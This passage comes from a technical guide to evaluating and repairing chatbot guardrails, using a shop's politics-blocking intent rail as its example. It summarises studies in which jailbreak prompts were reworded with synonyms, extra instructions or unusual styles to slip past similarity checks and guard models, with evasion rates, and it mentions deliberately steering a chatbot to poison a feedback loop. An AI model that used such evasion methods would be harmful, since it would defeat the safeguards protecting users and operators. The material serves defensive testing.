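NVIDIA's *Evaluation Methodology* is a more general guide to testing guardrails and reports no results. It recommends a single measure, the compliance rate, which is the percentage of test conversations that comply with a policy, out of those the policy applies to. Under a policy of staying on topic, the chatbot complies when it answers a permitted question and also when it refuses a forbidden one. The guide compares the rate to accuracy and leaves other measures, such as precision and recall, to other tools.

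A single rate can give a misleading ranking when one kind of message is rare. In the worked example, the rail with a 0.75 threshold missed about 15 of the shop's 100 political messages a month and wrongly refused about 169 of the other 9,900, so the chatbot would comply with the policy in 98.2% of conversations. If the shop turned the rail off and the language model answered every question, only the 100 political conversations would break the policy, and compliance would rise to 99%.

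A developer can work around this within the guide's format by restricting each policy to the conversations written for it. The shop could define one policy for refusing political questions and another for answering shop questions, then report the two rates separately. Both rates would still measure the final reply rather than the rail's label. NVIDIA's suggested comparison with a chatbot that has only a system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) is therefore useful.

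An older test of two language-model filters shows the same problem with real data. In January 2024, NVIDIA ran them on ToxicChat, a set of 10,165 user messages, 7.2% of which had been labelled harmful by people. One filter prompts a general model to judge whether a message is acceptable, and the other, Llama Guard, is a model trained for moderation. The error rates below are calculated from the published precision (the share of blocked messages that were harmful) and recall (the share of harmful messages that the filter blocked).

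| Filter | Accuracy | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model with a prompt | 66.5% | 15% | about 35% |
| Llama Guard | 94.4% | 56% | about 2% |
| No filter at all | 92.8% | 100% | 0% |

Llama Guard missed more than half of the harmful messages despite its high accuracy, which was less than two percentage points above that of having no filter. The general model caught most of the harmful messages but would have blocked too many harmless ones for use in a shop. Neither filter uses example similarity, so these rates don't carry over to an intent rail. But accuracy can also hide a high miss rate in an intent rail when few messages are on the blocked topic, so a buyer quoted 94% accuracy for a politics rail should ask what share of political messages it misses and what share of other messages it wrongly blocks.

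A reported block rate can also depend on how testers count errors. In another moderation test, gemini-1.0-pro blocked 63% of harmful prompts and returned an error on a further 36%. NVIDIA listed the errors separately because it is debatable whether they count as moderation. Counting them as blocks would have raised the rate to 99%.

### Attacks reworded to lower their similarity

GuardrailAgent looks for attack prompts, messages written to make a language model give answers that its developers trained it to refuse. Its first check scores a message by its similarity to the three closest stored attacks. If the score is too low to decide, a language model compares the message with summaries of 30 papers on attack methods. A message that passes both checks reaches the chatbot's model, and a final check examines the answer.

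The first check is much like a deny-side rail with a very long list of examples. Passing low-scoring messages to a language model also resembles embeddings-only mode with no fallback intent. So of the three evaluations, this one comes closest to testing an embedding-based rail under deliberate rewording.

Chang and colleagues took 1,440 attack prompts and had GPT-4o-mini swap words for synonyms in order to lower their similarity scores.

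| Outcome | Reworded prompts | Share of 1,440 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the similarity check | 232 | 16.1% |
| Also passed the language-model check | 48 | 3.3% |
| Also drew a harmful answer | 20 | 1.4% |

The 16.1% figure is the one to use for judging a similarity check, because the 1.4% also depends on the second check and on the chatbot's own training. The team used ChatGLM3-6B, an old model, because its built-in protection is weak. A better-protected chatbot would presumably have given fewer harmful answers, but the similarity check would have missed the same 232 prompts.

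#### Did the rewording help?

Before rewording, 6.9% of the prompts passed both input checks and 4.9% drew a harmful answer, so the reworded prompts were less successful overall. Chang and colleagues suggest that making a prompt less similar to known attacks may also weaken the features that make it work. Consistent with this, about 42% of the reworded prompts that passed both checks drew a harmful answer, compared with about 71% of the originals that passed.

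The paper doesn't explain why the language-model check caught more of the reworded prompts. Elsewhere it proposes that rewording weakened the patterns this check relies on, but that should have made the prompts harder to catch. Odd synonyms may have made them look more suspicious, but this is a guess that the test wasn't designed to settle.

The 16.1% also lacks a baseline, because the rewording test gives no figure for how many *original* prompts passed the similarity check. At least 6.9% must have, since that many passed both checks. Some of the 232 would therefore have got through anyway, and the rewording raised the share passing the similarity check by at most about 9 points.

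#### Why an intent rail could do worse

An intent rail might have a much higher miss rate than 16.1%, because the shop has only three political examples, while GuardrailAgent stored about 2,400 attacks. Some of the test attacks may also be near-copies of stored ones, since two of the attack types come from the same work as one of the stored collections.

Attack prompts are also unusual messages. Many use a fixed template, often with a role for the model to play, and swapping some words leaves most of the template in place. The stored examples contain the same framing, which makes the reworded prompt easier to match. A political question inside a customer's own story doesn't share its framing with the stored examples. A short question like "Who should I vote for?" has no framing at all, and swapping two words for synonyms changes two-fifths of it.

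Results for individual attack types support this. Across all its checks, the system caught every prompt from several types that use fixed templates. For two types with more varied wording, it caught 70% to 91%, depending on the target model.

The test also reworded messages only with synonyms, which keep a request explicit. In earlier triplet tests, encoders had much more trouble with hints. But the rewording was guided by similarity scores, which a customer can't see. The figure for an intent rail could therefore be higher or lower than 16.1%.

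In a separate test, Chang and colleagues added instructions to the end of the attack prompts. The two input checks together caught 93.1% of the prompts without additions and between 85.9% and 93.1% with them, depending on the kind of addition. They attribute the lower rates mainly to additions that distorted the original request, making it less similar to stored attacks and known methods. This is modest evidence that surrounding text can cause a rail to miss a request even when the rail has thousands of examples.

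#### False alarms on harmless prompts

The same study measured false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts, 100 of them role-play. It also tested three other safety systems on the same prompts and on the original attacks, so the results are directly comparable. The table shows the results with ChatGLM3-6B as the chatbot.

| System | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GuardrailAgent | 6.1% | 1.6% |
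| Llama Guard 4 | 28.0% | 0.1% |
| PromptGuard (checks input only) | 46.5% | 0.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 60.4% | 2.2% |

GuardrailAgent missed far fewer attacks than its rivals but raised more false alarms than two of them. Its advantage may partly reflect the overlap between stored and tested attacks. The harmless prompts were also easy. The team generated them by asking ChatGPT for legal, harmless requests, such as an email asking a professor for more time. By the categories in the shop's test, they are mostly ordinary traffic and harmless role-play, with few near misses. The figures also cover the whole system, so the 1.6% shouldn't be paired with the similarity check's 16.1%.

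Both of the false alarms the paper describes in detail were role-play. In one, the user asked the model to be a travel guide in Rome and plan a day of sightseeing. The paper doesn't report how many of the 16 false alarms came from the 100 role-play prompts, a number that matters to developers whose customers like to assign roles. If all 16 did, the false alarm rate among those prompts would be 16%.

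The stored prompt that matched the Rome request was also a request for a travel itinerary, with a budget and packing advice. It came from a public collection of attack prompts, but the published extract contains nothing resembling an attack. Chang and colleagues attribute such errors to cautious matching. A mislabelled example seems at least as good an explanation. If a shop accidentally stored "Where is my parcel?" as a political example, its rail would block delivery questions at any practical threshold.

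### Classifiers that change their verdict on a paraphrase

Rewording is still a problem when a trained classifier replaces embedding similarity. Pinneri and Louizos tested guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether a text is safe, using two sizes each of LLaMA Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma. Each model scores an answer's safety from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 means unsafe.

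A smaller language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote the answers, paraphrased them and filtered out paraphrases it judged to have changed the meaning. An answer counted as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases got the opposite verdict. The researchers grouped the answers by original score as confidently unsafe (up to 0.25), ambiguous (between 0.25 and 0.75) or confidently safe (0.75 or more). In a second test, they had answers rewritten in unusual styles, such as Shakespearean English, legalese and pirate talk. The table leaves out the ambiguous answers, where flips are least surprising.

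| Guard model | Unsafe answers, paraphrased | Unsafe answers, unusual style | Safe answers, paraphrased | Safe answers, unusual style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 3, 8B | 50.0% | 58.3% | 0.25% | 6.5% |
| LLaMA Guard 3, 1B | 75.0% | 84.9% | 0.80% | 13.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0% | 20.0% | 0.06% | 18.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7% | 27.3% | 0.77% | 49.4% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 42.3% | 0.58% | 9.7% |
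| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1% | 54.6% | 0.49% | 11.5% |

Ordinary paraphrases almost never flipped an answer from confidently safe to unsafe, but unusual styles often did. On a deny-side rail, a flip from unsafe to safe resembles a missed match, and the reverse resembles a false match. The resemblance is loose because the answers are grouped by the model's own scores, so a flip is also counted when a paraphrase corrects the model's mistake of calling an answer unsafe.

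#### Reading the flip rates

The large percentages for unsafe answers count an answer as flipped if any one of its paraphrases changes the verdict, so the rate grows with the number of paraphrases. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of changing the verdict, an answer with ten paraphrases would have about a 40% chance of at least one flip. A flip rate of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half of all paraphrases change the verdict.

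The results also omit the number of answers in each group, so rates such as 50% and 75% could come from very few answers. If 75% meant three answers out of four, the confidence interval would run from 30% to 95%. The paper's average of 44.5% for the larger LLaMA Guard is the unweighted mean of its three group rates (50%, 83.3% and 0.25%). If 980 of 1,000 answers were confidently safe and the other two groups had ten each, only about 16 answers (1.6%) would flip.

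Some paraphrases may have changed the meaning despite the filter. When the researchers tested Qwen on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, 64% of the pairs it accepted met the researchers' standard for closeness in meaning. Keeping only the pairs it accepted most confidently raised this to about 92% but excluded nearly all the genuine paraphrases. In one published example, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", and the larger LLaMA Guard's score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. The researchers treat this as instability, but the second sentence lets authorised people in, so some change in the score may be justified.

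The sets written by people are better evidence on this point because someone checked each paraphrase by hand. One set contains different ways of declining to answer, placed after many user prompts. With the larger LLaMA Guard, "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" had an average safety score of 0.976. For at least one prompt, however, its score differed from that of the original refusal by 0.99, almost the whole scale. The guard model usually handled the rewording well but occasionally reversed its classification, which an average would hide.

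#### What applies to an embedding rail

None of these percentages can serve as an estimate for the shop's rail. Guard models process a whole text with the conversation around it, while an embedding rail compares two lists of numbers, so a guard model's score of 0.5 has no counterpart on the cosine scale. The study also tested guard models on a chatbot's answers, which tend to be more uniform than customers' messages, and for safety rather than intent.

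The study gives developers a reason to test any replacement for an embedding rail with the same reworded messages. A trained classifier may be more accurate overall and still classify the same request differently when a customer writes like a pirate. Results also differed widely between ordinary paraphrases and unusual styles, which is a reason to include harmless role-play in the shop's test set.

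The shop can easily use the same measure. For each political message that the rail matches, it can count how many of the checked paraphrases the rail misses. For each harmless message that the rail lets through, it can count how many paraphrases the rail wrongly matches. It should report both the share of paraphrases that flip the rail's decision and the share of messages with at least one flip, because only the first doesn't depend on how many paraphrases the tester wrote. Readers still need to consider flip rates alongside the miss and false-match rates, because a rail that refused every message would never flip.

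## Repairing a rail that fails the test

If a rail misses too many political messages and also refuses too many harmless ones, moving the threshold won't fix both problems. The developer has to change the stored examples or the encoder, or add another check. The repairs below are listed roughly in order of how much computation they need per message, starting with the least.

| Repair | Cost | Error it mainly reduces | Error it may add |
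|---|---|---|---|
| More varied examples | A few hours of writing | Missed matches | False matches |
| An intent for near misses | A few hours of writing | False matches | Missed matches |
| A retrained encoder | Training data, training and a new threshold | False matches on negations | Missed matches, if training overdoes negation |
| A second judge for messages | A model call for some or all messages | Missed matches | False matches |
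| A check on the answer | A model call for each answer | Political answers that follow a missed match | Needless refusals |
| Storing the misses as examples | The check on the answer, plus someone to review what it finds | Missed matches | False matches |

After any of these repairs, the developer should rerun the whole test on fresh messages, because retesting only the group that did badly would miss any new errors in the others.

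### Adding examples

The shop's three political examples are all direct questions, so the obvious repair is to store some indirect ones. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the rail stored only "Who should I vote for?", at (1, 0). The message from the customer with her ballot paper, at (0.6, 0.8), scored 0.60, below the threshold of 0.75. If the developer stores her message as a second example, similar indirect messages will match too.

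The new example will also match harmless messages that lie near it. Suppose "Do you sell ballot boxes for a school election?" has the embedding (0.28, 0.96). Its similarity to the original example is 0.28, well below the threshold of 0.75. Its similarity to the new one is 0.6 × 0.28 + 0.8 × 0.96, or about 0.94, so the rail now blocks a question it used to allow. At this threshold, each example matches every message within about 41 degrees of it, whether political or harmless. A new example is useful if that region contains political messages that the other examples miss.

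Storing indirect examples is riskier than storing paraphrases because hints often sound like ordinary conversation. "I still can't make up my mind" is a request for voting advice on the eve of an election, but as a stored example it would probably match messages from customers choosing between two kettles. Storing hints that mention a ballot, a party or a candidate is safer, though the rail will still miss the vaguest ones.

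#### An intent for near misses

The developer can help the customer who wants ballot boxes by giving her question its own intent, such as "ask about election goods", with a helpful reply. Suppose the new intent's example, "Have you got ballot boxes in stock?", has the embedding (0, 1). Her message scores 0.96 against this example and 0.94 against the political hint, so she gets the helpful reply. But the margin is small, and another political hint that lies closer to the new example than to the political examples would get the wrong label.

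Negations are harder to handle this way. The developer could store "I'm not asking who I should vote for" under an intent for customers who mention politics in passing. A customer who writes "I'm not sure who I should vote for" does want advice, but her message shares nearly all its words with the stored example and could easily match it. The developer should add such pairs to the test set before storing any negations.

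A near-miss intent also helps only in software where intents compete, so it wouldn't help in AISIX, where the deny list takes precedence. On NeMo Guardrails' default path, near-miss examples compete with political ones for the five places in the language model's prompt. That may still help, since the model can compare the two kinds directly.

These invented results extend the shop's earlier test at a threshold of 0.75:

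| Stored examples | Indirect requests matched (of 60) | Near misses matched (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 24 | 27 |
| Plus ten indirect requests | 38 | 36 |
| Plus a near-miss intent as well | 35 | 12 |

In the table, the ten new examples catch 14 more indirect requests and cause 9 more false matches. In the shop's expected traffic, where near misses are much more common than hints, they would catch about two more political hints a month and refuse about 22 more customers. Adding the near-miss intent would cut refusals of near misses from about 89 a month to about 30 and would lose less than one political hint. A developer who adds indirect examples should therefore write near-miss examples at the same time.

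### Retraining the encoder

Better examples can't change how an encoder represents a negation or a hint, but further training can. Zhang and colleagues tried this after their triplet test. They started with 252,744 unlabelled messages from public dialogue datasets and processed each one as follows:

1. Falcon-40B, an open language model, described what the customer wanted. The software reduced this to an action and an object, such as "know distance".
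2. Following prompts written by experts, the model played the customer and wrote one message with the same intent (a generated positive) and one that departed from it (a generated negative).
3. A search added two real messages: one with the same action and object, and one with a different action and object but a similar embedding.

The team then trained the encoder to place positives close to the original message and negatives far away. For a message *u*, its positive *p* and all the negatives *n*ⱼ in the same training batch, the training increases the ratio

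exp(s(u, p)/γ) / Σⱼ exp(s(u, nⱼ)/γ)

Here *s* is the similarity and γ is a constant. A small γ gives much more weight to the negatives closest to *u*. A second term does the same with *u* and *p* swapped.

The table shows results for the large version of Instructor on the half of the data that the team kept for the final test.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hard triplet test, ordinary messages | 23.4% | 51.1% |
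| Hard triplet test, indirect requests | 3.3% | 20.4% |
| Negations closer to the negated intent's name | 79.4% | 83.1% |
| Indirect requests closer to the right intent's name | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| Right intent chosen from the full list, original messages | 86.2% | 87.2% |
| Right intent chosen from the full list, indirect requests | 34.1% | 37.2% |

The encoder's handling of negation improved much more than its recognition of indirect requests. The rise from 3.3% to 20.4% doesn't show that recognition improved as much, because an encoder can pass that test either by moving the indirect request closer or by moving the negation away. If the indirect requests had moved much closer to the right intents, accuracy on them should have risen by more than 3 points. The smaller version of Instructor gives a slightly more hopeful result. It placed 81.0% of indirect requests closer to the right name,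 up from 67.0%, but its accuracy on the full list rose only from 31.1% to 33.8%.

#### What each kind of training message did

The results depended heavily on the mix of training messages. The team compared mixes on the other half of the data, where the untrained encoder scored 22.5% on the hard triplet test with ordinary messages. Training without the generated negatives lowered this score to 16.7%. Training without the generated positives raised it to 56.7%, but accuracy on the full list of intents fell from 86.1% to 83.0% for original messages.

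Training on every prompt the team had written was also a mistake, because it made the encoder too likely to treat a plain request as a refusal. Only 73.9% of ordinary requests were then closer to the right intent's name than to its negation, down from 90.1% before the training. In a shop's rail, an encoder like that could handle "I'm not asking who I should vote for" correctly but miss "Who should I vote for?" The best mix left out three of the prompts, and the team could not have known which three without testing.

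For the shop, this repair would mainly help customers who mention voting to rule it out, though not reliably, since the negation was still the closer message in about half of the triplets after training. It would do little for the customer with the ballot paper. The training takes only a single pass over the data on one cloud machine, but generating the messages takes a large model and choosing the mix takes several rounds of testing. The developer then needs a new threshold sweep, as with any change of encoder.

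### Training a classifier to ignore wording

A developer who adds or switches to a trained classifier can also train it to give paraphrases the same verdict. Pinneri and Louizos did this with the six guard models whose flip rates they had measured. Their method needs no human labels. They collected the guard model's safety scores for a set of paraphrases of each answer, computed one target score for the set, and trained the model to score every paraphrase closer to that target.

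The choice of target mattered. Suppose five paraphrases of an unsafe answer score 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95, where anything below 0.5 counts as unsafe. The mean is 0.52, so using it as the target would train the model to score all five as safe. Pinneri and Louizos found that averaging did push scores upwards in this way, and accuracy on a separate set of labelled answers fell. Their method checks whether the scores are skewed and, if so, moves the target towards the main cluster. In this example it would choose about 0.25, the 25th percentile, so all five would count as unsafe.

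With that target, the average flip rate fell by 45% to 81% across the six models. Accuracy on the labelled answers rose by 1 to 3 percentage points for five of them and barely changed for the sixth. The flip rates are unweighted averages over groups that may be very small, so the modest gain in accuracy is firmer evidence.

A consistent classifier can still be wrong. The smaller ShieldGemma model ended with the lowest average flip rate of the six, 6.5%, but its accuracy was only 49%. Training on paraphrases teaches a model to classify them the same way, so if it misclassified the original message, it learns to misclassify the paraphrases too.

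The effect was also mixed on unusual styles that the training had not included, such as legalese and pirate talk. The table shows the flip rates on these styles for the larger LLaMA Guard and Granite Guardian models.

| Guard model | Unsafe answers, before | Unsafe answers, after | Safe answers, before | Safe answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 3, 8B | 58.3% | 37.0% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
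| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 20.0% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 26.9% |

Both models became less likely to pass an unsafe answer because of its style and more likely to flag a safe one. The paper presents the method as generalising to new styles, but for these two models only the first result supports that. A shop that tried it should expect fewer missed matches and possibly more refusals for customers who write in a pirate style, so the retest should include harmless role-play. The method might also work for an intent encoder, but this study trained only classifiers that judge answers.

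### Adding a second judge

A second judge is a model that reads the message after, or alongside, the similarity check. In embeddings-only mode, the simplest way to add one is to leave the fallback intent empty. Another option is NVIDIA's Llama 3.1 NemoGuard 8B Topic Control, which uses the developer's written rules and the conversation so far to label messages on-topic or off-topic.

The rules can assign the chatbot a role, such as a shop assistant who handles orders, returns and stock. According to NVIDIA's model card, anything outside the role counts as off-topic by default, and the developer can list further subjects to block within it. A model that follows such rules could plausibly accept the request for ballot boxes and reject the one for voting advice, though both mention an election. Because the model also receives the conversation, it might correctly classify follow-up questions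 such as "And which would you pick?"

#### How accurate the topic model is

The model comes from *CantTalkAboutThis* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used language models to write 1,080 conversations that followed a set of rules, then inserted user messages that strayed from those rules and trained models to turn those messages away. For a harder test, two experts wrote 100 straying messages for 20 conversations about banking, a subject absent from the training data.

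| Model | Caught, messages written by GPT-4 | Caught, messages written by experts | On-topic messages turned away, expert test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, no extra training | 74.0% | 52.5% | 0.3% |
| Mixtral, no extra training | 47.3% | 5.0% | 0% |
| 43-billion-parameter model, trained on Mixtral's conversations | 99.8% | 94.9% | 3.3% |
| 8-billion-parameter model, trained on Mixtral's conversations | not listed | 81.0% | 0.5% |

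The last row is the closest published guide to NVIDIA's current model, which is the same size and had the same kind of training but uses a newer base model. NVIDIA's model card lists F1 and accuracy as its measures but gives no values. The 81% is based on 100 expert messages, so its confidence interval runs from about 72% to 87%, and it would be wider if messages written for the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together.

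Even the trained models' small error rates on legitimate messages can affect many customers, because nearly all the shop's messages are legitimate. If the shop ran the judge on every message, a 0.5% error rate on the 9,900 that aren't political would turn away about 50 customers a month. The larger model's 3.3% rate would turn away about 327, more than the 169 expected from the similarity check. With only 100 political messages a month, the larger model would catch about 14 more of them but turn away about 277 more customers.

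The untrained models' results may be somewhat too low, because the testers identified refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "I am sorry" and could have counted a tactful change of subject as a failure. These models are also more than two years old, and a current general model would probably do better. The shop's own results could still be higher or lower than the published figures, because NVIDIA trained its model on nine subject areas, including banking, travel and law but not retail. NVIDIA recommends thorough testing outside those areas.

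#### How much time it takes

An extra judge needs one model call, so it should add much less delay than the three-call procedure that Rebedea and colleagues timed in 2023. A small classifier may add very little. On 1 September 2026, Red Hat, a software company that helps develop NeMo Guardrails, demonstrated a new rail in version 0.23 that passes each message to a trained text classifier. A 200-million-parameter model that detects attempts to override a chatbot's instructions took about 90 milliseconds per message on a laptop.

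The classifier judged 12 of the 13 demonstration messages correctly, but with so few messages, the confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 67% to 99%. The author also chose the messages to show the weaknesses of an earlier rail that matched fixed phrases. That rail blocked all four harmless messages that contained a suspicious phrase, including one from a player who wanted a backstory for a Dungeons & Dragons character. The classifier allowed all four. A shop would need a classifier trained on political messages to get the same speed. NVIDIA's topic model needs only written rules, but it is 40 times as large, and NVIDIA's model cards give no response time for it.

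At the slow end, GuardrailAgent's input checks call a language model several times and took 6.8 seconds per message. Its check on the answer took another 3.6 seconds. Chang and colleagues attribute most of this time to waiting for an outside service. The checks cost under one cent per message, so a shop with 10,000 messages a month would pay under $100, and the delay would be the bigger problem.

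#### Which messages to send

Sending the judge only the messages that score below the threshold saves time, but the judge can't correct mistakes in messages that score above it. The request about the mug never reaches the judge, just as it never reaches an empty fallback intent.

Suppose the shop's judge catches 81% of the political messages it receives and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. With those rates applied to the earlier sweep, the rail would miss about 6% of political messages and wrongly match 16.5% of the rest at a threshold of 0.75. At 0.85, it would miss 11.5% and wrongly match 8%. With a good judge, the shop can therefore let the similarity check decide only the clearest cases, though more messages then have to wait for the judge.

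Alternatively, NVIDIA's topic model can run as an input rail, which is how its documentation configures it. The topic model then checks every message before the intent rail does, and the chatbot refuses if either one flags the message. As a result, the chatbot refuses every message that either one flags by mistake.

### Whether the judge makes the same mistakes

The arithmetic above holds only if the judge does as well on messages the rail missed as on messages in general, and it may do worse. A second judge gives little protection if it misreads the same messages.

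Sreedhar and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that has just booked a flight to Miami. A request for a good book is an abrupt change of subject and easy to catch, but a question about the best beaches near Miami is a small step away from the task. The experts' messages tended to have a higher cosine similarity to the chatbot's previous turn than GPT-4's did, and the models did worse on them. This is some evidence that messages an encoder places close to permitted text are also harder for a model that reads the whole conversation. However, the two sets of messages also differed in which rules they broke. Two thirds of GPT-4's messages broke the rule about permitted subjects, compared with one third of the experts', which more often broke rules about tone or the order of the conversation.

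A political message inside a refund request is a worrying case for the shop, because it can score low against every political example and the judge can also mistake it for a refund problem. Long conversations are another risk. Sreedhar and colleagues found that nearly all the models strayed more often as conversations grew.

#### Checking the answer too

A check on the chatbot's answer uses different text from the rail, so the two should be less likely to fail in the same conversations. The customer with the ballot paper never asks for voting advice, but an answer that recommends a party is plainly political. The output check can therefore be a simple rule about what the chatbot must not say, however the customer phrased the message.

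Two published tests of this idea gave very different results. Rebedea and colleagues had a language model check 100 harmful and 100 helpful requests, first at the input only and then at both the input and the output. With text-davinci-003, adding the output check stopped 10 of the 13 harmful requests that the input check had missed, raising the share blocked from 87% to 97%. It also raised the share of helpful requests blocked from 3% to 5%.

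Chang and colleagues looked only at attack prompts that had drawn a harmful answer. GuardrailAgent's input checks missed 13.7% of these prompts, and its output check caught just 15.9% of those misses.

| System | Missed at the input | Share of those caught at the output |
|---|---|---|
| GuardrailAgent | 13.7% | 15.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 40.8% | 13.7% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 56.2% | 3.1% |

The difference probably comes more from the prompts than from the systems. Every prompt in this table had already succeeded against the chatbot's model, and many were written to change the form of the answer as well as the question. The 13 requests in the 2023 test had got past only one check, and some may have led to harmless answers that were easy to refuse.

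These low rates could mean that the input and output checks share blind spots, or that the output checks are weak on every kind of answer. Telling these apart would require running each output check on the answers to prompts that the input check caught, and the published figures don't include that comparison. AutoDefense, which checks only answers, caught 47.3% of all the harmful ones, but it is a different system and faced an easier mix of answers.

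The shop can run the missing comparison itself by turning off the intent rail, collecting the chatbot's answers to all 200 political test messages, and running the output check on every answer that breaks the rule. Suppose the check catches 90% of these answers when the rail would have stopped the message, but only 40% when the rail would have missed it. Then the rail and the check tend to fail on the same messages, and multiplying their miss rates would make the combination look much safer than it is. The tester should also run the check on answers to harmless messages, since an answer about ballot boxes may well mention an election, which could trigger the check.

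### Learning from misses

A chatbot with an output check can use what the check catches to improve the rail. GuardrailAgent does this automatically. When a prompt gets past the input checks but the output check stops the answer, the system keeps the prompt as a candidate for its list of stored attacks. A similar prompt should match at the input next time.

Chang and colleagues tested this loop starting with no stored attacks and adding none from other sources. The share of attacks detected at the input rose from 0.033 to 0.800 after about 90 attack prompts, averaged over three runs. For attacks built on fixed templates, a handful of stored examples brought detection close to 100%. Detection stayed much lower for the two types with more varied wording, because each new attack was less similar to the stored ones.

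Customers' political questions are more like the varied attacks than the templates. The shop would also learn slowly. At a threshold of 0.75, it expects to miss about 15 political messages a month. If its output check caught one in six of the resulting answers, the loop would gain two or three examples a month. The same team's test reached 0.800 on a stream of only attacks.

#### What the loop cannot see

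The loop adds examples only from misses that the output check catches. In the test of successful attacks, that check let through about 84% of the answers that followed an input miss, and none of those prompts would have become examples. Wording that defeats both checks can therefore keep working indefinitely while the number of recorded misses falls. A developer who watched only that number would think the rail was improving.

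The feedback loop can't learn from false matches either. When the rail refuses the customer with the mug, the chatbot produces no answer for the output check to examine, so nothing in the loop reveals the mistake. Each stored example can widen the range of messages that the rail refuses, and no step narrows it. The published results for the feedback test cover only detection, so they don't show how many harmless prompts the growing list would have blocked.

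A false alarm at the output can make the rail refuse later questions. Suppose a customer asks whether election-day opening hours apply in her town, and the check wrongly stops the answer as political. If the loop stores her question, the rail will refuse everyone who asks about opening hours that day. Someone could also cause such refusals deliberately, by steering the chatbot into giving political answers to messages that are mostly about deliveries.

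A person should therefore read each candidate before the rail uses it, decide whether it meets the written definition of the intent, and look for a near miss to store alongside it. GuardrailAgent makes this harder because, to protect privacy, it keeps summaries or embeddings instead of the original prompts when feedback is turned on. A reviewer can't tell from an embedding whether a customer asked for voting advice or a ballot box. A shop that wants to review its examples has to keep the text for a while, with personal details removed, and tell its customers.

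The review and the loop both miss messages that every check let through, so the developer still has to label random samples of ordinary traffic, as in monitor mode.
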